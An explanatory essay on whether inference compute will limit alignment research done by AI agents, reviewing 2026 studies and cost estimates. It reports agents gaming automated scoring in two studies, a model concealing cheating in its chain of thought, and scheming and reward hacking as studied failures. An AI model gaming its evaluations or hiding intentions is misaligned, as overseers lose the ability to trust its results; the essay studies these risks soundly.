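# Inference compute as the limit on alignment research done by AI systems

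## The argument that compute replaces researchers as the limit

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Capability research is work on making those systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost. The leading AI companies do both, using much the same skills and the same computers. Alignment remains an open problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that he believed no lab had solved it sufficiently (Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, 2026).

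So far people have done most alignment research, and the number of people doing it has set its pace. Since 2022 several researchers have argued that this will change. If AI systems can do this research, a developer can get more of it by running more of them, and the limit moves from the supply of researchers to the supply of computing power, or compute.

### What alignment researchers do

Much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). One group trained models on insecure computer code and found that they became notably misaligned. Another trained a model not to show bad intentions in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and found that this hid the cheating without removing it. Carlsmith calls this empirical alignment research and contrasts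 it with conceptual alignment research, which people have to judge by thinking and arguing because nobody can run a decisive test in time. Conceptual research includes formal definitions of agency, accounts of how an AI system might go wrong, and the overall case that a given system is safe. The distinction depends on how the work can be checked, regardless of how clever it is. Einstein's theory of relativity would not count as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, because observations could test it.

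Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, adds direct alignment work, which makes one particular system better behaved, for instance by auditing the data it learns from. He expects AI to take over empirical work most readily, because that work needs many of the same abilities as capability research. He classes the design of measurements as conceptual work, although in current practice it is mixed in with the experiments and is often the hardest part of them. So AI can most easily do experiments toward a target that somebody has already made measurable, and the argument about compute is strongest for that work.

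### The five inputs

Suppose a team wants to know whether penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat will stop it from cheating. The project needs skilled labor to write and debug the code and analyse the results, and experiment compute for the training runs and tests. It also takes elapsed time, because adding people doesn't shorten a three-day run. Finally, it needs human judgment to decide whether the question is worth asking, and whether a fall in written plans means less cheating or better concealment.

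Inference compute becomes relevant only when an AI system does part of the work. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference means running a model after it has been trained, and every token the model handles takes some chip time. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model reads the result as new text before writing its next step. A research agent repeats this loop for hours. When agents supply the skilled labor, that labor therefore uses the developer's inference compute.

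The binding input is the one whose increase would speed the research most, while more of the others would add little. An invented example shows how the binding input can change. Each finished study takes 100 hours of skilled work, 200 chip-hours of experiments and 2 hours of senior judgment. In a month, a team has 1,000 hours of skilled work, 10,000 chip-hours for experiments and 100 hours of judgment. It has enough skilled work for 10 studies and enough of each other input for 50, so it finishes 10. Agents then take over all the skilled work, and each hour of it takes one chip-hour of inference.

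| The team's month | Studies its skilled work allows | Studies its experiment chips allow | Studies its judgment allows | Studies finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| People only, twice the experiment chips | 10 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Twice the people | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Agents, 3,000 chip-hours of inference | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Agents, 4,000 chip-hours of inference | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
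| Agents, 8,000 chip-hours of inference | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When only people do the research, skilled labor is the limit, and doubling the experiment chips changes nothing. With agents on 3,000 chip-hours, inference compute is the limit, and another 1,000 chip-hours yields ten more studies. At 8,000 chip-hours, the last 3,000 are wasted because experiments and judgment each limit the team to 50 studies. The example assumes that every study needs fixed amounts of each input, so no input can substitute for another. In real research some substitution is possible (a careful planner may need fewer runs), and much of the dispute is about how much.

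### The argument in four premises

1. Researcher time now limits alignment research. (See "Human judgment as a competing limit".)
2. AI agents can do the work. (See "Whether AI agents can stand in for alignment researchers".)
3. Copies of an agent cost only compute, so their number grows with the supply of chips and not with the training of people. (See "What an hour of AI research costs".)
4. The compute available for this is scarce. (See "How many AI researchers a company's chips can run" and "Dividing inference between capability and safety work".)

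The conclusion is that inference compute becomes the binding input to alignment research.

The evidence that researcher time is the limit comes mostly from researchers' own accounts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, write that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Working on well-specified problems takes time away from the vaguer and riskier ideas that most need a person. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes the same shortage in the slow cycle of proposing a fix, running the experiment and checking that the fix works elsewhere. These researchers are well placed to know, but they are describing their own work and do not measure the shortage.

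Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues instead that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He thinks AI is unlikely to replace people at this within 18 months of March 2026, when he was writing. On this view, the judgment column of the table already holds the smallest number. If he is right, cheap skilled labor helps much less than the argument implies.

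Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude now writes almost all of the research code, runs standard procedures mostly by itself, audits other models for misbehavior and reads most of the transcripts. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Leike grants that research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth doing, may prove hard to automate. He is not very worried, partly because such decisions take up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

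Even a small share of work left to people limits how much automation can raise output. If people must still do a share *s* of the work, and the rest takes none of their time, output per person can rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*. The ceiling is tenfold if people do a tenth of the work and a thousandfold if they do a thousandth. A task that takes one hour in a hundred holds nobody up today, but it becomes the limit once the other ninety-nine hours are automated. Leike made this point in Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, saying that getting a lot of work out of an AI system that does alignment research would mean automating 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks.

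A trained model is a large file of numbers that is expensive to produce, but a developer only has to produce it once. Each new human researcher takes years to train, whereas each additional copy of an AI researcher (one running instance of the model working as a research agent) needs only chips, called GPUs, to run the same file. As Leike told Filan, "all you need to do is buy more GPUs".

Copies are cheap partly because they are alike, but that likeness is also a drawback. A commenter under *Alignment is not solved* objects that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, will tend to make the same mistakes and all miss them. A thousand copies may therefore do as much coding as a thousand researchers but much less checking. The objection seems logically sound to me, but the size of the effect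 is an empirical question.

The objection seems sound, though how much it matters is an empirical question.

Chips for automated alignment research are scarce because a developer can also use them to serve paying customers, train the next model, run experiments, or run agents that do capability research. Carlsmith lists too little compute as one way automated alignment research could fail even after it becomes possible, along with too little time, staff, money and attention from leadership. If chips were plentiful, agents would do as much research as anyone could use, and something else would be the limit.

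Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that neither experiments nor judgment limits research before inference compute does. There is some reason for hope about experiments, because Carlsmith thinks that empirical alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments do. But he notes that if the early, most compute-intensive stage of training produced models that secretly scheme against their developers, researchers would have to try many variants of that stage, and the compute needed would rise fast. The section "Chips for running researchers and chips for running experiments" covers the condition on experiments.

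### Where the idea comes from

The idea took its present form in March 2022, when Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, or alignment MVP, on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In the software business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts or aligned in every respect.

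The proposal rested on two claims. The first was that alignment research was short of talent, so an automated researcher would let an organisation turn compute, and therefore money, into progress. The second was that judging an idea is often easier than having it, so a model could produce a hundred ideas, or a million, and people could pick out the best. If people can recognise the good ideas, the second claim makes inference compute a source of research quality as well as quantity. Leike also saw the main danger, which is that a system able to do empirical alignment research would probably speed up other machine-learning research too, perhaps by more than it sped up alignment, because the day-to-day work is much the same.

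In July 2023 OpenAI adopted the proposal. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured. The team planned to find a training method that still works on tasks people struggle to judge, check the resulting model for bad behavior, and test the procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the procedure detects them.

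Filan asked Leike what problems would be left for an automated alignment researcher to solve if people could already align it. Such a system would have to be clever, creative, able to plan and expert in the ways AI goes wrong, which makes it sound dangerous. Leike answered that the order in which models acquire abilities is an empirical question, and that a model could be very useful on small, well-defined tasks without pursuing long-term goals of its own. He added that automation should favor alignment, because the alignment community was much smaller than the capability community and would gain more from the same help. That last point holds while headcount sets each field's pace, but once compute does, the balance between the fields depends on how a developer divides its chips.

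Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives the fullest argument that safety work must be automated if capability work is. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps build still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use improves their ability to handle the next, more capable system. If the capability loop speeds up greatly while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few, they will run out of time unless developers hold capabilities back or the problem needs only a little labor.

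He also argues that an alignment MVP is the better first target. An aligned superintelligence could do excellent alignment research, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage it even if they could not build an aligned superintelligence without the MVP's help.

The reasoning is valid as a comparison of difficulty, but it doesn't address danger. Carlsmith spends most of the essay on the danger, especially on how people could tell good automated research from bad. He thinks it unwise to rely on any of the alternatives he considers: an easy problem, plenty of time by default, a long global pause, or copying human brains into software. He also thinks automated research would still need time, because a frantic burst of it during a rapid takeoff in capabilities would be extremely dangerous.

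The condition in Carlsmith's argument has become less hypothetical since he wrote. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. Anthropic cites this automation as the reason for its own program. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it notes that current models already help develop their successors and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much.

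Wen and colleagues, including Leike, summed up the argument when they described their agent, the automated alignment researcher (AAR), as one that "turns compute into alignment progress". Thousands of AARs running in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that AI can simply take over from here, but it also calls for ways to turn more compute into better alignment, so this hope is not limited to people who believe in the automated researcher. Wen and colleagues themselves do not expect compute to be the next thing to run short. They think the bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations that measure whether an agent's idea worked.

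## Whether AI agents can stand in for alignment researchers

The second premise is that AI agents can do alignment research. Researchers published the most direct tests of it in 2026. In two Anthropic studies, agents scored better than experienced people on alignment problems. In a study led from Princeton University, agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and authors of those papers rejected the results. The results seem to differ mostly because the groups chose different kinds of problems.

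An outcome-gradable problem is one whose answers a program can score, such as making a model flatter its users less, as measured by four specific tests. Wen and colleagues, who introduced the term, note that most of today's alignment research isn't outcome-gradable. In an open-ended problem, such as why models flatter people and whether more capable ones will do it more, someone has to decide what would count as an answer, what evidence would settle the question, and when to abandon an approach.

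A researcher could run experiments on either of those, so both are what Carlsmith calls empirical research. But only some empirical research can be scored, and success on that part is weak evidence of success on the rest.

When an agent's results can be scored, it can try a change, keep it if the score goes up, and try again. Researchers call this hill-climbing. It takes little sense of which ideas are promising, because the agent can test the unpromising ones too. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. If that is right, compute can partly substitute for taste, at least where results can be scored.

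### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. It stands in for the problem of how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, which nobody can study directly yet. A small, weak model takes the role of the human supervisor. It labels a set of training examples, getting many of them wrong, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. If the larger model merely copies the weak one, it learns the mistakes too. The researchers hope it will draw on what it already knows and end up better than the weak model.

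The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

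The teacher model had half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. Their main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, shared storage for code, and access to a remote server that scored its predictions. The workspaces held none of the correct labels, and nobody gave the agents a procedure to follow. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours (one agent-hour is one copy running for one hour), their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, meaning that a student with an unreliable teacher did almost as well as one with the correct labels. The whole run cost about $18,000.

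Those two numbers are only loosely comparable. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they had 112 hours between them, about a seventh of what the agents had. This doesn't weaken the argument about compute, since the appeal of agents is that extra hours require only more chips. But the study can't show that an agent is better than a person hour for hour.

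The 0.97 is probably also somewhat high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test data helped select the method as well as evaluate it. As a cleaner check, the researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on new kinds of data, allowing changes to the settings but not the design. The top method scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

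Most of the methods were intuitive and simple, but Wen and colleagues describe a few as alien. Their example, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on only the half of the teacher's labels that best fit the student's internal picture of the data, for instance where similar examples carry the same label. Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers also report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. This matches Leike's 2022 claim that judging an idea is often easier than having it, although here the researchers could rely on a score for most of the judging.

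The agents did much better when each started in a different place. Wen and colleagues gave each one a deliberately vague direction, such as tools for looking inside models or reweighting the training data. Nine agents without these hints soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. They still reached almost three times the human score, but they were slower and finished well behind the others. In preliminary runs, more detailed guidance lowered performance, whether it was a fixed workflow or a prepared list of specific ideas.

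Nine copies of one model with the same instructions tend to pursue similar ideas, so they offer less variety than nine researchers would. Nine vague hints, which a person can write quickly, were enough to make the copies explore different ideas. It is unknown whether a few hints would do the same for thousands of copies.

In the last and most practical test, Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using the training systems Anthropic uses for its products. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested at full scale. The method relies on the large model's untrained preferences between pairs of replies, and the researchers attribute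 the failure to these being too weak on production data to correct the labels. They suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely. A single attempt with one method is weak evidence that agents' discoveries fail to transfer, but the result fits what the researchers observed elsewhere, that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

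### Ten known failures

The August 2026 study moved from one puzzle to ten familiar faults. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure:

- sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief)
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes)
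- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal)

For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had 48 hours to fix a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

Four other agents first wrote a survey of the published research. Each of the five then worked in a loop. It read the survey and the shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules and the paper. The agent then trained the small model on a modest fixed budget, received a score, and posted it for the others.

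Chen and colleagues designed the score so that a method would be unlikely to do well by luck. For each of three to five benchmarks, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero. They also excluded any method that clearly lowered the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

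Several checks suggest that the improvements were real:

- The agents never saw one benchmark for each failure. On all ten of these, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model.
- Chen and colleagues ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations, and the agents' methods did better than no treatment on almost every failure and conversation length.
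- The gains held when they applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size.
- Agents that climbed only a single benchmark produced nothing that generalized.

The last of these checks is also a warning, because the method needs several good benchmarks for each failure, and people built the ones it used.

Beating an untreated model is also a low bar. In side experiments on sycophancy, the complete setup closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' work was clearly useful, but most of the fault remained.

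To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

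But the researchers each submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, so they could not iterate. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods that had each received a score. Chen and colleagues say that this biases the agents' number upward, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that agents with feedback beat people without it. A lab choosing between a new hire and a batch of agents would presumably give the new hire a GPU and let them try again, but nobody tested people under those conditions.

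Human-written starting ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each began from one of the researchers' ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference.

Every run, with or without a researcher's suggestion, began from the same survey of human research, so the results don't show that agents can do without human ideas. Chen and colleagues say the test doesn't settle whether human ideas help. In a single run on sycophancy without the survey, the score was nearly nine points lower. The agents also stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a published technique. On power seeking, 95 percent taught the model to prefer better responses over worse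 ones, mostly with one well-known algorithm.

The quality of existing methods may explain why different starting points mattered so much in April and so little in August. The known methods for weak-to-strong supervision, the April problem, were poor, so exploring different approaches helped. In August the agents were working on a well-studied failure, and their job was to refine a decent method already in the literature.

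The paper's title limits its claim to well-characterized failures. It describes the work better than the title of a blog version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits that limit. Agents also sometimes gamed the scoring in both of Anthropic's studies. The researchers excluded the cases they caught, which were 39 of 1,601 methods in the August study.

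### Aligning a stronger model

In these main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. The argument for automated alignment research eventually depends on the reverse, an AI system helping to align a successor more capable than itself. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some training on alignment-relevant data but not most of the alignment training Anthropic gives a released model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

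Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, because fixing one can worsen another. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples, while published recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands or more. It scored 65 percent for alignment on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

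That is a striking result for so little data, but the comparison makes the agent look better than it should. Sonnet 5 was optimizing against the same audit that supplied the final score, whereas Petri had been the independent test in the main experiments. The 65 percent is also the best of more than 50 attempts. The audit covers ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to produce a model that behaves well in general. Anthropic adds that nobody has checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. This is a serious gap because a developer would normally continue training the model. Two points on the index is also a very small step up in ability, so the test provides little evidence about a successor that is far more capable than its supervisor.

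Even so, this attempt went better than the one on Sonnet 4 in April. One difference is that in April the researchers carried over a method that agents had found on small models, whereas Sonnet 5 worked directly on the large model. Wen and colleagues had suspected that ideas found on small models might do worse than those found directly on large ones. If they are right, agents will need to run their trials on large models, and each trial will take more compute.

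### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended problems. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on the question without seeing the paper, and people who had written the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

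One of the papers concerned the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. It had authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. The other paper concerned TabPFN, a type of model for data in tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the data it has already processed.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which did so well in the August study. Each had six days, $3,000 of API credit (prepaid use of the model), money for GPUs, and open web access. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

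The reviewers' scores were low, with originality on the personas question the one partial exception.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues before the experiment, and 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

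The agents' problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests with artificial data, though it had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

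Each agent could also ask a copy of itself to review the draft, and these reviews never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later, but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting again.

Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent and could not turn the remaining inference compute into progress. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. More thinking at each step did seem to help, since earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off went worse. Compute was more of a constraint in a rerun of the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and had little left for testing its chosen solution at scale, but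 it also made most of the same mistakes.

This study has several limitations. It covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favored their own way of answering the question. The agents had six days, much less than the original authors had. The instructions required a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement in AI is close. The papers were judged by the standard of a top conference, which plenty of useful alignment work would not meet. Still, overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far below that standard, and the reviewers' complaints were mostly about basic choices of data and inference.

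The agents did find a few things that interested the reviewers. One concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave broadly. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not have this effect. A person might well follow up on that result, and finding leads for people to pursue is perhaps the most likely near-term use of agents on open-ended questions.

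Newer evidence points in a similar direction. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on general research topics in twelve weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with preprints by people. The agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigor (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and slightly lower on novelty (7.05 against 7.45). People had set the broad directions, and the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. The scores deserve only modest weight because AI judges may share the agents' blind spots.

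It is unclear how long this weakness will last, because OpenAI reports fast improvement in its agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that the agents finish without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, and OpenAI still counts research judgment and experiment planning among their weaknesses. These figures are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems, and they cover tasks that take a person hours, whereas the questions in the Princeton study had taken people months.

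### Which alignment work the evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for reducing failures that people already know how to measure. It comes mainly from Anthropic, which has released the code for both of its studies so that others can repeat them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the April setup to study how agents sway one another, but it relies on stored scores and so is not a replication.

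Work on capabilities gives some independent support. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trained a raw four-billion-parameter model for 104 hours on automatically scored tasks. They raised its score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, level with the 66.5 of the version that the model's developer had trained and released. Their model also matched that version on a separate set of similar tasks. Much like the agents in the August study, they mostly combined known methods and fixed problems they found through their own measurements.

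Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is also the best evidence about what Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work, but it covers only the part that an audit can score.

AI agents can partly stand in for researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret. The agents made real discoveries and came close to experts at finding the pieces that respond to one concept and not to similar ones, but they fell far behind at using those pieces to steer what a model writes. They also often misread their own measurements, which is worrying in a field that aims to read models correctly. Better tools alone may not fix this. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey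 of the field, current tools for looking inside models have so far given such agents no clear advantage.

Designing the tests, which Cotton-Barratt counts as conceptual work, still depends heavily on people. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people and agents build benchmarks together and found that people play a pivotal part, above all in coming up with the ideas. The August study depended on this human work, because people had chosen and checked its benchmarks before any agent started.

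None of these experiments tests the rest of conceptual research, such as judging whether the overall case for a system's safety holds, which is also where an agent's errors would be most likely to go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes one way to begin: give agents the notes and code from finished research projects, and compare how well agents and people continue the work. That could extend the evidence to the vaguer parts of alignment research, but only to questions that people have already answered.

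## What an hour of AI research costs

The third premise is that each new copy of an agent costs only compute. A developer short of researchers might willingly pay more for a copy than for a person, but the price determines how much research a budget can buy. Published figures run from 40 cents to $350 an hour. They are hard to compare because people define an hour differently and include different costs.

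### Two kinds of hour

An agent-hour is one hour of running one copy of an AI system, while a human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person does in an hour, however long the AI takes to do it. An agent-hour can produce many human-equivalent hours of work, as when an agent writes a program in ten minutes that would take a person all day. It can also produce almost none, if the agent spends the time on an approach that a good researcher would already have dropped.

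Sometimes an agent spends most of a project waiting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project on neural-network design that lasted about ten weeks. The agent spent roughly 90 percent of that time waiting for chips to become free or for training runs to finish. An agent uses few tokens while it waits, so a project like this has a very low price per clock hour, and that price doesn't measure how much research the agent did.

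Human-equivalent hours have a different weakness, which is that the amount of work done in an hour depends on who does it. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. It is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours. METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, and agents did worse on messier ones. A price per human-equivalent hour based on these tasks is therefore probably too low for research.

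### What a token bill consists of

At every step, an agent's model must process the whole record of its work so far, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers cache the processed record so the model doesn't have to process it all again, and they charge much less for reusing it.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) has figures detailed enough to break down the cost of running an agent. Its agents answered questions about scanned financial records rather than doing research, but they worked in the same kind of loop as research agents. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 per million read from the cache, $5 per million written to it, and $20 per million of output. In an average attempt, the model read 2.31 million tokens from the cache (about $0.46), wrote 150,000 to it (about $0.75) and produced 16,100 tokens of output (about $0.32). These made up nearly all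 of the $1.56 that an attempt cost, and output was only about a fifth of the total. Without a cache, the same attempt would have cost about $10.

The price of an agent-hour depends on engineering as well as on the model. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well models plan experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a small change to one agent's software so that it used the cache better. The agent's token costs fell about fivefold, with no difference in its measured performance.

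Dividing each model's total cost in *TreasuryQA Bench* by its total running time gives about $13 per agent-hour for Opus 5.5, $8 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and $3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But Argon took much longer over each attempt, so its average attempt cost $2.45, more than Opus's.

### What a developer gives up

Those are all API prices, which outside customers pay. A developer that runs its own model pays for chips, electricity and staff instead, and list prices are a poor guide to that cost. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, notes that subsidies and strategic pricing may put list prices far from cost. Customers can also pay less than the list price through batch rates and enterprise agreements.

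The developer's own cost can still understate what it gives up. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent-hour sells for $20 and costs $6 to provide. If a customer would have bought that hour, using it for research costs the developer $20, because it spends the $6 and loses $14 of profit. If the chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, the hour costs it less than $6, because it has already bought the chips.

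Leading AI developers rarely seem to leave chips idle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a week in August when new security restrictions cut the chips assigned to training and experiments with its Astra models by 59 percent. Work on other models grew enough to offset about 85 percent of the cut. When the chips always have another use, the API price is a reasonable first estimate of what an agent-hour costs a developer, even though no money changes hands. The estimate is rough because the displaced work may be a training run that has no market price.

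### The cost of a success

An hourly price leaves out how often the agent succeeds and what it costs to find out. The cost of one good result is

cost per success = (cost per attempt ÷ success rate) + cost of checking

An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, so the cost per attempt is multiplied by four. The checking term covers the whole cost of finding the good result, including the time people spend rejecting bad ones.

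In a hypothetical example, a researcher could do a task in eight hours at $150 an hour, or $1,200. An agent works for ten hours on each attempt, and a person needs one hour to check it.

| Case | Agent cost per attempt | Success rate | Agent cost per success | Checking per success | Total | Total per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 per agent-hour | $220 | 25% | $880 | $600 | $1,480 | $185 |
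| $4 per agent-hour | $40 | 25% | $160 | $600 | $760 | $95 |
| $22, but more reliable | $220 | 50% | $440 | $300 | $740 | $93 |
| $22, and a program does the checking | $220 | 25% | $880 | about $0 | $880 | $110 |

In the first case, the agent costs more overall even though its hourly price is about a seventh of the researcher's. Doubling its success rate saves about as much as cutting its hourly price by four-fifths, because fewer failures also mean less checking. When the agent's price is $4 an hour, human checking is about four-fifths of the total cost, so further price cuts would save little. On an outcome-gradable problem, a program does most of the checking, which is a large part of why agents look so cheap on such problems.

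The formula applies only if each new attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that fails for the same reason every time has a success rate of zero on that problem, however many attempts it makes. Open-ended research may be closer to this second case. When the Princeton-led team reran one of its questions with a different company's model, the new agent made most of the same mistakes.

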